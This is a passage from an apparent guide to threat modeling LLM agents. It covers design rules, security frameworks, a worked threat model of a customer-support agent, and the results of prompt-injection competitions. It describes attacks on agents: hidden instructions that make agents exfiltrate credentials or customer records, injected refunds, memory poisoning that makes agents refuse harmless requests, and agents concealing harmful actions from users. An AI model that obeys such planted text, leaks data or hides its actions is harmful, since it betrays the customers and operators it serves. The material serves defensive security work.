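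Designers can easily mark a tool wrongly, though. Willison's collection of posts on the trifecta includes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. An online integration guide containing malicious instructions in one-pixel type could make the agent collect the user's credentials and send them out by visiting a malicious site in its browser. Requesting a page sends information to whoever runs the site, which a designer might miss by thinking of a browser only as a way to read.

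The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent with no access to private data can still delete files or post spam on a stranger's instructions.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, covers more of these cases. It also lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate externally. An agent should have no more than two of them within one session. If it needs all three, it shouldn't act autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check should supervise it.

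Meta's rule usefully adds the ability to change things, so it covers an agent that issues refunds as well as one that leaks addresses. But an agent with only two of the properties isn't necessarily safe. One that reads strangers' text and can edit a public website may vandalise it, even without access to private data. One that can read and change a company's database can delete the wrong table with no attacker involved. The rule limits the harm from prompt injection, but a team that uses it as a general safety test will miss accidents like the deleted table.

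Checking the properties one session at a time can also miss risks carried over in memory. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's webpage on Monday and saves a note to its memory. On Tuesday it starts a new session with access to private data and email. The second session appears to have only two of the properties, but the note may contain the stranger's instructions. The team has to count memory as an untrustworthy input unless it knows where everything in it came from.

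Human approval, the usual safeguard when an agent needs all three, isn't very reliable either. The camera buyer approved the $80 ceiling. Frequent approval requests also annoy users, and vendors have an incentive to reduce them. Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, on several paid plans.

### What the agent-specific frameworks ask for

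A design rule takes minutes to apply, but it covers only the threats its author anticipated. Several organisations have published broader frameworks, and the analyst's tasks differ considerably from one to another.

MAESTRO stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. Huang divides an agentic system into seven layers:

1. Foundation models
2. Data operations, such as databases and document retrieval
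3. Agent frameworks, the software toolkits for building agents
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the others
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, businesses and each other

The analyst reviews a list of threats for each layer, then considers how the layers interact. This helps find parts that a team would leave out of a diagram. Few people would think to ask whether an attacker could tamper with the monitoring system, but layer 5 includes that threat. However, some threats are sorted oddly. Tool misuse is in layer 7, along with fake marketplace reviews and manipulation of agents' prices. A company with one simple agent might skip that layer as irrelevant and miss what is probably its main threat.

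Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, proposes a different set of seven layers, with separate layers for memory and tool execution. Chu also sorts attacks by how long they take to unfold, from a single model call to several sessions. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested the slow attacks. Chu also warns that actions that are each authorised can cause harm in combination. A layer-by-layer review could miss this, just as an element-by-element review could.

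The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a much shorter checklist. Its ten entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. A team can get through them in one meeting. But the entries overlap, so teams can't simply count threats by entry. The camera attack, for example, involves at least goal hijacking, tool misuse and misplaced trust.

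MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, much as ATT&CK does for ordinary computers. Analysts can use it to trace an attack from one technique to the next, so it is a natural source for the threat analysis stage of PASTA. Like PASTA, it is weak on attacks that nobody has tried yet, and it doesn't help much with accidents, such as an agent deleting a database by mistake.

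NIST released its draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), on November 9, 2026, and is accepting comments until December 18. It describes mitigations and, like the previous edition (NIST, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The new edition focuses on attacks on agentic systems and indexes them separately, according to the bulletin announcing the draft (NIST, 2026). The taxonomy's stated aim is to establish a common language, which is useful when two teams use "poisoning" to mean different things, but a team still has to work out where to look in its own product.

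| Framework | What the analyst does | Where it is most useful | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Goes through seven layers and their interactions | Finding parts of the system that the team forgot | Threats in a layer that looks irrelevant |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Asks whether each of ten risks applies | A first review with little time | Anything outside the ten |
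| MITRE ATLAS | Follows an attacker through known techniques | Planning realistic attacks | Accidents and new attacks |
| NIST draft taxonomy | Classifies attacks and looks up mitigations | Agreeing on terms | Threats specific to one product |

All four are compatible with STRIDE. A team could draw its usual diagram, go through the six categories, and then use the OWASP list to look for anything it missed.

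No published experiment seems to have tested whether any of these frameworks helps analysts find more threats. The comparison by Aviv and colleagues involved no human analysts using STRIDE. *Securing Agentic AI* applied MAESTRO to a single network-monitoring agent. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), another extension of STRIDE, reports one sandbox case study with the small model Llama-3-8b. Its mitigations cut the attack success rate from 80% to 15% in that study, but this measures how well the mitigations worked, and a team using plain STRIDE might have chosen the same ones.

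Researchers could easily test the new frameworks by giving two groups of analysts the same agentic product, as they did with the newspaper software and the home monitoring service, and letting only one group use MAESTRO or the OWASP list. Until someone does this, the case for the new frameworks is that they describe agents more realistically. That is a decent reason to try one, but not to expect much higher recall.

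### Impact first, likelihood second

A longer list of threats makes prioritizing them more important. Teams traditionally rank threats by multiplying each one's impact by its likelihood. Microsoft argues that this fails for AI products with very many users, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day.

The arithmetic depends on the size of the product. A failure with a probability of one in a million per interaction happens this often on average:

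| Interactions per day | Failures |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | One every 100 days |
| 1 million | One a day |
| 2 billion | 2,000 a day |

Microsoft's figure of "thousands" therefore applies only to the very largest products. But even the smallest product in the table would have three or four such failures a year, which is too many if each one empties somebody's bank account.

The traditional formula can make rare failures look negligible partly because people leave out the number of interactions. If one interaction in a million fails and each failure costs $50,000, the expected cost is only five cents per interaction. At 2 million interactions a day, that comes to $100,000 a day, so the traditional formula also gives an alarming answer when a team includes the number of interactions.

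One reason not to rely on likelihood is that attackers can raise it by repeating an attack. An injected instruction that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A team that hasn't launched yet also has no record of failures from which to estimate likelihood.

Microsoft instead proposes prioritizing threats by impact and using likelihood to choose the type of response. A severe failure gets attention first even if it is rare, and the response may be manual, such as escalating the case to a person. A frequent failure needs automatic controls because nobody could review every case. Microsoft also wants teams to write down what the product must never do and to have an explicit response plan for every threat they identify, however unlikely.

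Ignoring likelihood is sensible for the worst outcomes, but it may not narrow the list much, because almost any threat to an agent that can send emails has some terrible worst case. The beginners at the self-driving company already tended to rate threats too highly, and telling them to ignore likelihood might make that worse. A detailed scoring scheme may help. When Aviv and colleagues had eight outside raters score 25 of the AP2 threats on 21 factors, the severity bands matched the original ones in 111 of 120 ratings. Some of that agreement could be chance, and raters can agree on a wrong answer.

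Microsoft overstates one contrast with older practice when it says traditional threat modeling assumes teams can mitigate risks completely. Accepting a risk has long been one of the standard answers to "What are we going to do about it?". Microsoft's practical advice is much like David C's on prompt injection. Both recommend limiting the damage when the model misbehaves, for instance by restricting its tools or requiring approval for irreversible actions.

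Microsoft also recommends repeating the review as the system changes. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. NIST says the proof supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. A review before launch is still worthwhile, but the team should plan to repeat it.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies in Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published their guidance on May 1, 2026. They sort the risks into five categories:

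- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task requires, such as an email assistant that can write to any inbox.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices in how a company sets up the system. For example, it might check an agent's permissions only at start-up and rely on the old answer for every later request.
- Behaviour risks include agents that misinterpret their goals, follow an attacker's instructions or behave differently when someone is evaluating them.
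- Structural risks arise from the connections between agents and tools. One agent may invent an answer that the others accept as fact.
- Accountability risks make it hard to work out what went wrong. If several agents jointly approve a bad payment, the logs may not show which of them caused it.

Unlike STRIDE, these categories include both accidents and attacks, but they are less precise. The agencies' example of a privilege risk, the purchasing agent that kept its excessive access, would fit just as well under design and configuration.

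Before deployment, the agencies want an organisation to model threats realistically, using an up-to-date taxonomy of agent risks. It should test the agent in a sandbox, have people attack it, and rehearse how to detect and recover from a compromise. It should also define who is legally accountable for the agent and who owns the risk. The launch should be gradual, starting with limited access and autonomy and expanding them only if evaluations go well. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

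For threat modeling, the agencies recommend OWASP's generative AI material and MITRE ATLAS, but they also warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models may not fully capture attacks unique to agents. OWASP's newer Top 10 for agents looks like the better choice, but the agencies list it only under further reading.

They also recommend STPA, the safety method from the Mars lander example, which is old but suits agents well. The team can treat each tool as a command. Because STPA doesn't assume that commands come in a fixed order, the team can begin the analysis without predicting what the agent will do.

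The agencies' strictest advice, given in the introduction, is that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that took this literally couldn't launch a refund agent, which OpenAI's developer guide treats as an ordinary example. Many companies will probably ignore the restriction, and they will need the rest of the guidance more than cautious companies do.

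That guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices, with no overall ranking and no figures on how much any of them reduces risk. A small team can't follow them all before launch. It could reasonably start by limiting the agent's permissions and checking its tools for the lethal trifecta, because both take little effort while the design can still change and neither requires the team to predict the agent's behaviour.

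## A threat model of a customer-support agent, worked through

The online shop now adds an LLM agent to its support-ticket service. The agent has five tools, which let it read a ticket, search the shop's help pages, look up a customer record, issue a refund and send an email. The shop wants it to handle routine tickets and leave the rest to the support workers.

The first four steps of this analysis follow published advice. Microsoft recommends starting with assets, setting "never do" limits and mapping where untrusted data enters, and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* explains how to rate tools. The count of tool sequences, the grouping of threats and the launch record were devised for this example, so nobody has tested whether they help a real team. The mitigations are all published ideas, but matching them to the threats is specific to this example. The shop's dollar limits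 are illustrative.

### Assets, limits and untrusted text

The shop's obvious assets are its money and its customers' data. Microsoft adds less tangible ones, such as users' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions, and warns that teams often protect these too little. For the shop, they include customers' confidence that an email from the support address is genuine, which a team could easily forget because it isn't stored in a database.

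The team then writes down what the agent must never do:

- Send one customer's data to anybody else.
- Email anyone except the customer who opened the ticket.
- Refund more than the customer paid, or send the money anywhere except the original payment method.
- Refund more than $500, whatever the reason.

Ordinary code can check the last three. The first is harder to check because a program can't easily tell whose data a paragraph contains, so the team will have to enforce it indirectly.

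The ticket is the main source of untrusted text. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list tickets alongside webpages, PDFs and emails as content that an outside attacker may control.

The help pages are safer. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a similar chatbot for a furniture retailer. It rates the risk from the company's internal documents as low, partly because the company could find out which employee had planted an instruction. This rating assumes that the documents don't include product reviews, which anyone can write.

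Customers type parts of the customer record themselves, such as their names and delivery notes. SecurityWeek describes an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that used stored text like this. Researchers put instructions into a web form, which saved them in the customer database, and the agent followed them when an employee later asked it to process the entry. The shop should therefore treat those fields as untrusted, even though they come from its own database.

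### Rating the tools

OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk. The factors include whether the tool can change anything, whether the action is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. The shop's ratings might look like this:

| Tool | Access | Can the shop undo it? | Permissions | Money at stake | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Read | Nothing to undo | Ticket database | None | Low |
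| Search help pages | Read | Nothing to undo | None | None | Low |
| Look up customer record | Read | Nothing to undo | Customer database | None directly | Medium |
| Issue refund | Write | Rarely | Payment system | Up to $500 a time | High |
| Send email | Write | No | Support mailbox | None directly | High |

OpenAI recommends using the ratings to decide when to pause for a check or hand over to a person. That works well for refunds, but each rating covers only one tool, and the worst data leak requires both a lookup, which the table rates as medium, and an email.

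### Counting the sequences

If the agent uses each tool at most once, it can make 5 different single calls, 5 × 4 = 20 sequences of two calls and 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 sequences of three:

5 + 20 + 60 = 85

The team can discard most of these. A stranger's instructions usually enter with the ticket, and the lasting harm comes from a refund or an email. The team therefore keeps only the sequences that start with the ticket and end in one of those two actions. Two of these have two calls. Another 2 × 3 = 6 have three calls, because any of the three remaining tools can go in the middle. That leaves eight:

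| Group | What the agent does after reading the ticket | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Look up → email | 1 |
| Fraud | Refund; search → refund; look up → refund; email → refund; refund → email | 5 |
| Abusive messages | Email; search → email | 2 |

The sequence that ends "refund → email" counts as fraud because the refund is probably more harmful than the email. Four other sequences start with the ticket, include a refund or an email, and then continue with a search or a lookup. They add nothing to the shorter sequences they begin with.

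A group with only one sequence can still carry serious risk, as Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* shows for data theft. Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent that McKinsey had made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, then emailed it instructions. The agent fetched dozens of customer records and emailed them to the attacker, with no human involved. Zenity reported the problem in February 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix in April. From its own tests, Zenity concluded that the fix mainly filters out malicious prompts, and warned that differently worded ones could still get through.

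The eight sequences also cover some honest mistakes. For example, a customer might write that "the blue one" arrived broken, and the agent might refund the wrong item.

*ChainFuzzer* (2026) automates a related search. It finds tools whose code can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a system command, and works backwards to the tools that could pass data to them. A language model then discards any chain that an agent wouldn't plausibly use for a realistic task. This filtering keeps the list manageable when there are many tools, but it is risky in a threat model because an attacker may want a chain that no legitimate task would need. The shop has only eight sequences, so it can keep them all.

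### What the count leaves out

The figure of 85 covers only sequences in which the agent never uses a tool twice. If it can reuse tools, there are 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sequences of up to three calls, and the eight dangerous ones become 12. The four new ones involve two refunds, two emails, or a second ticket followed by a refund or an email. AdExchanger reports a test of the last kind, in which a support ticket contained an instruction for any AI agent reading it to email data from someone else's ticket.

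The filter also depends on the agent reading the ticket first. If the agent can look up a customer before opening the ticket, the private data is already in its context when the malicious text arrives. Six sequences have another call before the ticket and a refund or an email after it. The shop can rule these out by having the harness open one ticket at the start of each run and block any others, which also prevents the attack that AdExchanger described.

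Longer chains are harder to rule out. If the agent can use each of its five tools at most once, there are 325 possible sequences, and 32 of them start with the ticket and end in a refund or an email. *STAC* (2025) generates attacks of two to six calls in which every call except the last must look harmless by itself, with a target of at least a third having four or more calls. A team that checked only chains of up to three calls would miss these longer attacks.

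All 32 sequences end in the same two tools, refund and email, so this matters less than it might seem. If the shop puts its strictest controls on those tools, the controls apply whichever sequence the agent followed. Counting the sequences is more useful for finding these shared endpoints than for getting a total.

The count also treats each run as separate. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an attacker planted a made-up policy rule in an agent's long-term memory, and the agent then refused harmless requests in later sessions. Similarly, a malicious ticket might plant a rule in a support agent's memory that certain customers always get a full refund, and another ticket could trigger the fraud weeks later.

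Finally, the shop might divide the tools among several agents. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) describes a customer-service system in which one agent sorts requests, another finds information and a third changes accounts. Instructions hidden in a customer's message pass from the first agent to the third, which accepts them because they came from another agent. If the team counted sequences for each agent separately, it might find no dangerous ones.

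### Choosing mitigations

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger any consequential action. The support agent reads a stranger's ticket first, so under a strict reading it could never issue a refund. One of their designs for the furniture chatbot comes close to this by comparing each message with a list of approved requests and acting on only messages similar enough to one of them, but it blocks any reasonable request the developers didn't think of. The shop wants a more flexible agent, so it has to let tickets influence actions and limit the damage a bad ticket can do.

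**Data theft.** The team narrows the agent's credentials so that during each run the lookup tool can return only the record of the customer who opened the ticket. It also removes the address field from the email tool, so the agent writes the message and ordinary code sends it to that customer.

Each measure covers a case that the other doesn't. If an attacker forges a victim's address on a ticket, the lookup returns the victim's record, but the email goes to the victim. If the attacker writes from their own account, as in Zenity's test, the fixed recipient doesn't help because the attacker is the recipient, and only the narrower credentials protect other customers. Schneider recommends at least two independent controls for every high-priority step in an attack. The second case has only one, so the team should test the credential restrictions especially carefully.

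Emails to fixed recipients can also leak data through their contents. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside websites, and when the user opened the message, loading an image could send data to an attacker. The shop should therefore send plain text and allow links only to its own help pages.

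**Fraud.** The refund tool accepts only an order number, an amount and one of four reasons. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends passing on structured fields like these instead of free text, though it says this doesn't fully remove the risk. Code then checks that the order belongs to the customer, that the total refunded doesn't exceed the price paid, and that the money goes back to the original payment method.

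The shop also needs to enforce the $500 limit outside the model. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a product that runs separately from the agent's code and checks each tool request before allowing it. It denies any request that no rule permits. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example with a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule shown requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. That mistake is harmless, but one that allowed refunds over the limit might not be. AWS also publishes a sample test that tries a $750 refund, which wouldn't reveal an error at the boundary. The shop should test $499.99, $500 and $500.01.

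A rule like this applies to each request separately, so it would allow ten refunds of $499. The refund tool therefore has to keep running totals. Suppose the shop stops automatic refunds for the day once they total $2,000. Even if all of them were fraudulent and nobody noticed for a three-day weekend, the shop would lose at most $6,000, plus any fraudulent refunds that a worker approved.

None of these checks can detect whether a customer is lying. In *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model played customers who tried to talk retail support agents into breaking a written policy. In one scenario, the customer wanted a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval. The six models tested failed in 28% to 48% of conversations, including some where the agent resisted the attack but mishandled the legitimate part of the request. Fixed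 checks on the tool calls reduced the average failure rate from 39% to 31%. Such checks can miss a violation that is evident only from the conversation, and a false claim that a kettle arrived broken may pass all of them. Human support workers can't always detect false claims either, so the shop may already have a budget for them.

**Abusive messages.** Because the recipient is fixed, nobody can use the agent to spam a list of strangers. But someone could open a ticket in a victim's name, fill it with insults and let the agent quote them in its reply to the victim. The agent should therefore not quote tickets.

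For emails that confirm a refund, the shop can also remove the customer's message from the context before the agent writes, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for their chatbot. The agent needs only the order and the amount, and removing the message also removes any instructions injected in it. The agent still has to read ordinary questions to answer them, so someone will probably get it to write something silly and post a screenshot.

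### When people approve by habit

The shop rarely gets refunded money back, so the team also requires a support worker to approve any refund over $50. OpenAI recommends human oversight for large refunds, at least until a company has more confidence in its agent. But the approval helps only if the worker actually considers each request.

Evidence from coding agents suggests that users often miss dangerous commands when they review permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the requested actions are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only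 about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers weren't working on their own projects, and a support worker may find a suspicious refund easier to recognise than a suspicious command. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the shop should take the result seriously. If it handles 100 refunds a day and one worker must approve them all, they will pass the 50th halfway through the day. If the worker reviews only the 20 over $50, they will probably stay more alert, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so the $500 limit should apply even to refunds that a worker approves.

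The content of the request matters too. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of the individual permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In most of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, but in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The shop's approval screen should show the amount requested alongside the item, the price paid, the customer's explanation and any earlier refunds.

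The team can also measure whether approval works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and planting wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. Schneider would increase scrutiny automatically once approval rates exceed 95%, but a careful reviewer will also exceed that rate if the agent is right 97% of the time. Planted proposals avoid this problem because the team knows the right answer. The team needs a fair number of them, though, because by the rule of thumb for rare failures, a reviewer who catches all of 20 planted refunds could still be missing up to 3/20, or 15%, of bad ones.

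### Adding a web browser

Customers often ask where their parcels are, so the shop considers giving the agent a web browser to check couriers' tracking pages. With six tools, the number of sequences of up to three calls is:

6 + 30 + 120 = 156

The browser is both a source of untrusted text and a way to send data out. If every run still starts with the ticket, 15 sequences now end in a refund, an email or a web request, compared with eight before. If a run can also start with a webpage, there are ten more.

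When the agent reads web pages through a browser, the author of any page it visits can interfere with an honest customer's request. Previously, an attacker had to open a ticket or get text into a customer record. In a test from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), the user only asked an agent running on GPT-5.2 to summarise a thread on a telecom forum. The agent read the poisoned thread, refunded a non-refundable gift-card order, and then returned an ordinary summary. The attack also tampered with the agent's tools, so the thread alone may not have been enough.

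An attacker could use the browser to send data out, bypassing the fixed recipient. In the Agentforce attack, the researchers instructed the agent to put customers' email addresses into a web request to their server. In the shop's case, the agent would read the ticket, look up the customer and send the data out by opening a page, without using the email tool. The narrower credentials would still limit the leak to one customer's data, but an attacker who had forged that customer's address could get the data that the fixed recipient was meant to protect.

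Microsoft advises rethinking a feature if a team can't defend it without unacceptable harm to the people affected. The agent doesn't need the whole web to find a parcel. A tool that sends a tracking number to the courier and returns one of a few fixed statuses would be enough. The tool would carry no free text, and the agent couldn't choose the destination. There would still be 156 sequences, but only ten would start with the ticket and end in a refund or an email, and none of those ten would have a new source or a new way out.

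### When to reopen the review

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* calls threat modeling an ongoing mindset, which is hard to put in a calendar, so the team lists specific changes that should reopen the review. Schneider names new tools, data sources and capabilities as reasons to update a threat model. The five triggers below make this more specific, and each follows from a step in the analysis:

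- **A new tool** changes the ratings and the sequences, as the browser did. So does a new power for an old tool, such as an email tool that can attach files.
- **A new data source** changes who can attack. If the shop adds product reviews to its help pages, the list of tools stays the same, but any reviewer can now try to influence another customer's refund.
- **A new model** leaves the diagram unchanged but makes the old test results unreliable. Under the same policy and the same attacks, the best and worst models in the study by Hashemi Rad and colleagues differed by 20 percentage points.
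- **Longer autonomy** means more calls without a person. Raising the limit from three calls to five increases the dangerous sequences from eight to 32. Deng and colleagues also show an agent turning a basic security check into firewall changes and a complete outage, through steps that each seemed justified. Raising the $50 approval threshold belongs here too.
- **Persistent memory** breaks the assumption that each run is separate, so the agent's memory joins the list of untrusted text.

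The review doesn't have to start from scratch each time. A new model mainly requires repeating the tests, while a new tool requires revisiting the ratings and the sequences. The team can configure the harness not to start if the model or the list of tools differs from the launch record, so nobody has to remember the rule.

### The launch record

The launch record fits on one page and shows what the team decided. For the original five tools, it might look like this:

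| | Data theft | Fraudulent or mistaken refunds | Abusive messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A ticket makes the agent send out another customer's data | An injected instruction, a lie or a misunderstanding leads to a refund that isn't due | The agent sends something false, insulting or dangerous in the shop's name |
| Owner | Database engineer | Payments engineer | Support manager |
| Mitigation | Lookup limited to the ticket's customer; fixed recipient; plain text with links only to help pages | Structured fields; original payment method; $500 limit; $2,000 daily total for automatic refunds; approval over $50 | Fixed recipient; no quoting of tickets; customer's message removed before refund confirmations |
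| Test | Request another customer's record directly, then through 300 malicious tickets | Try $499.99, $500 and $500.01; exceed the daily total; plant 20 wrong refunds for approval | Send 300 abusive tickets and read the replies |
| Residual risk | A bug in the lookup restriction would expose other customers | Up to $2,000 a day in false claims, plus bad refunds that a worker approves | An embarrassing reply that somebody publishes |
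| Accepted by | Head of technology, with date | Head of finance, with date | Managing director, with date |

Below the table, the team records the model and its version, the five tools and the five triggers.

Tests of ordinary code need far fewer attempts than tests of the model's replies. If code enforces the refund limit, the team can test it by calling the tool directly with a few amounts at and just above the limit. The model's replies vary, so even 300 tickets without a failure can't rule out rare failures, which is another reason to put the important limits in code.

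The person who accepts a residual risk should have the authority to take on the loss on the shop's behalf and to delay the launch. It shouldn't be the person who built the mitigation, because the builder has an interest in calling it finished.

The last entry explains how to switch the agent off:

1. Revoke its access to the refund and email tools. It can still read tickets, but it can't do any more harm with them.
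2. Stop new runs and send incoming tickets to the support workers.
3. Cancel any refunds waiting for approval.
4. List the tickets that the agent left half finished, such as those where it issued a refund but didn't tell the customer.

Any support worker on duty should be able to take the first step without asking a manager. Microsoft suggests that software can also revoke access automatically for some kinds of failure. Reaching the daily refund total early in the morning would be a sensible trigger.

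A team can't rely on certification to ensure that its agent has a kill switch. Schneider compared AIUC-1, an externally audited security standard for AI agents, with OWASP's list of agent risks and found that the July 2026 version of AIUC-1 still didn't require one. The shop should rehearse the whole shutdown procedure before launch with the support workers, who will have to answer all the tickets once the agent stops.

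## Attack tests on agents and what they add to design review

The shop's launch record calls for 300 malicious tickets, but the team still has to decide what to write in them and how to score the results. Researchers have run similar tests on agents since at least 2024, and their results show how much depends on those two decisions.

### How a prompt-injection test works

A test pairs a legitimate task with an instruction planted in something the agent will read. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to send a plumber's invoice to an accountant, and a tester has planted text in another email asking the assistant to send the user's calendar to an outside address. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks whether the accountant received the invoice (task success) and whether the outside address received the calendar (attack success).

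Task completion and attack resistance need separate scores because an agent that refuses to open any email is safe from attacks delivered by email but useless. An agent can also both complete the user's task and follow the attacker's instructions. If the task was to send an invoice, the user sees that it went out and has no reason to look further.

The most popular test of this kind is AgentDojo, which simulates office software, a bank, a travel service and Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the planted text sits where a stranger's words would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email. The benchmark also gives the agent each planted task openly, as an ordinary request, to check whether it can do the task at all. An agent that can't book a hotel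 for its user won't book one for an attacker either, so its low attack score would reflect only that inability.

AgentDojo's early results are now mainly of historical interest. Its creators described their attacks as relatively simple, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that such fixed attacks had stopped working on the strongest models by mid-2025. A vendor that advertises a near-zero score on these attacks has shown only that its model isn't badly out of date.

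### The Gray Swan competition

People can try attacks that aren't on any list. The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's AI standards centre CAISI and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Participants hijacked every model, and they hijacked even the most resistant one at least 44 times.

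Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Agents that call tools, like the shop's, were easier to hijack (4.8%) than coding agents (2.5%).

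In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and also hid it from the user in its final reply, which lowers the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but in nearly half of those cases its reply did not hide the action. Disclosure does little to help a customer whose address has already gone to a stranger.

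Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. The rates are averages over every attempt, including clumsy ones and early experiments, so a skilled attacker could do better. The test conditions did favour attackers. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to find this out, and the organisers asked vendors to turn off their filters.

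The researchers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Testing an agent only with attacks collected from weak models will therefore probably make it look safer than it is. An attacker can practise on a strong model and then use the successful attacks against the shop.

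Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also started a bug bounty for agents in the software customers use, which should be closer to the conditions a product team faces.

### Why one success rate misleads

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, though, as results for two older Claude models show. The Decoder reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, and VentureBeat reported those for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The last column shows the success rate we would expect if tries were independent, calculated from the rate for a single try.

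| Model | Tries | Attack success | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

The formula works fairly well for ten tries but is much too pessimistic for 100, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average is still 1%, but after 100 tries the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios, and more tries can never raise that above 50%.

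For a product team, the share of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeds is often more useful than the success rate per attempt. In the competition, participants hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Those same attempts against Opus succeeded 0.5% of the time, but a manager deciding whether to launch would probably react very differently to that figure than to 13 of 37 scenarios.

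The setting matters just as much. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but most attacks through a graphical interface eventually succeeded. Averages over different kinds of attack can hide similar differences. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections into documents that models use to write compliance paperwork and found an average attack success rate of 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. Four kinds of attack succeeded 5% of the time or less, so at least one other kind must have succeeded much more often than the average.

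Even the same attack on the same model can succeed at different rates. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that one attack succeeded in two of 150 runs and then, later the same day, in 14 of 150. If the shop had run only the first test, it might have recorded a success rate of 1% instead of 9%.

Rankings aren't stable either. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study of safety tests, Conley and Chang (2026) found that models ranked differently when the tester could continue the conversation instead of sending one message. A customer trying to talk the shop's agent into a refund will probably write more than once.

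### Attackers who adapt

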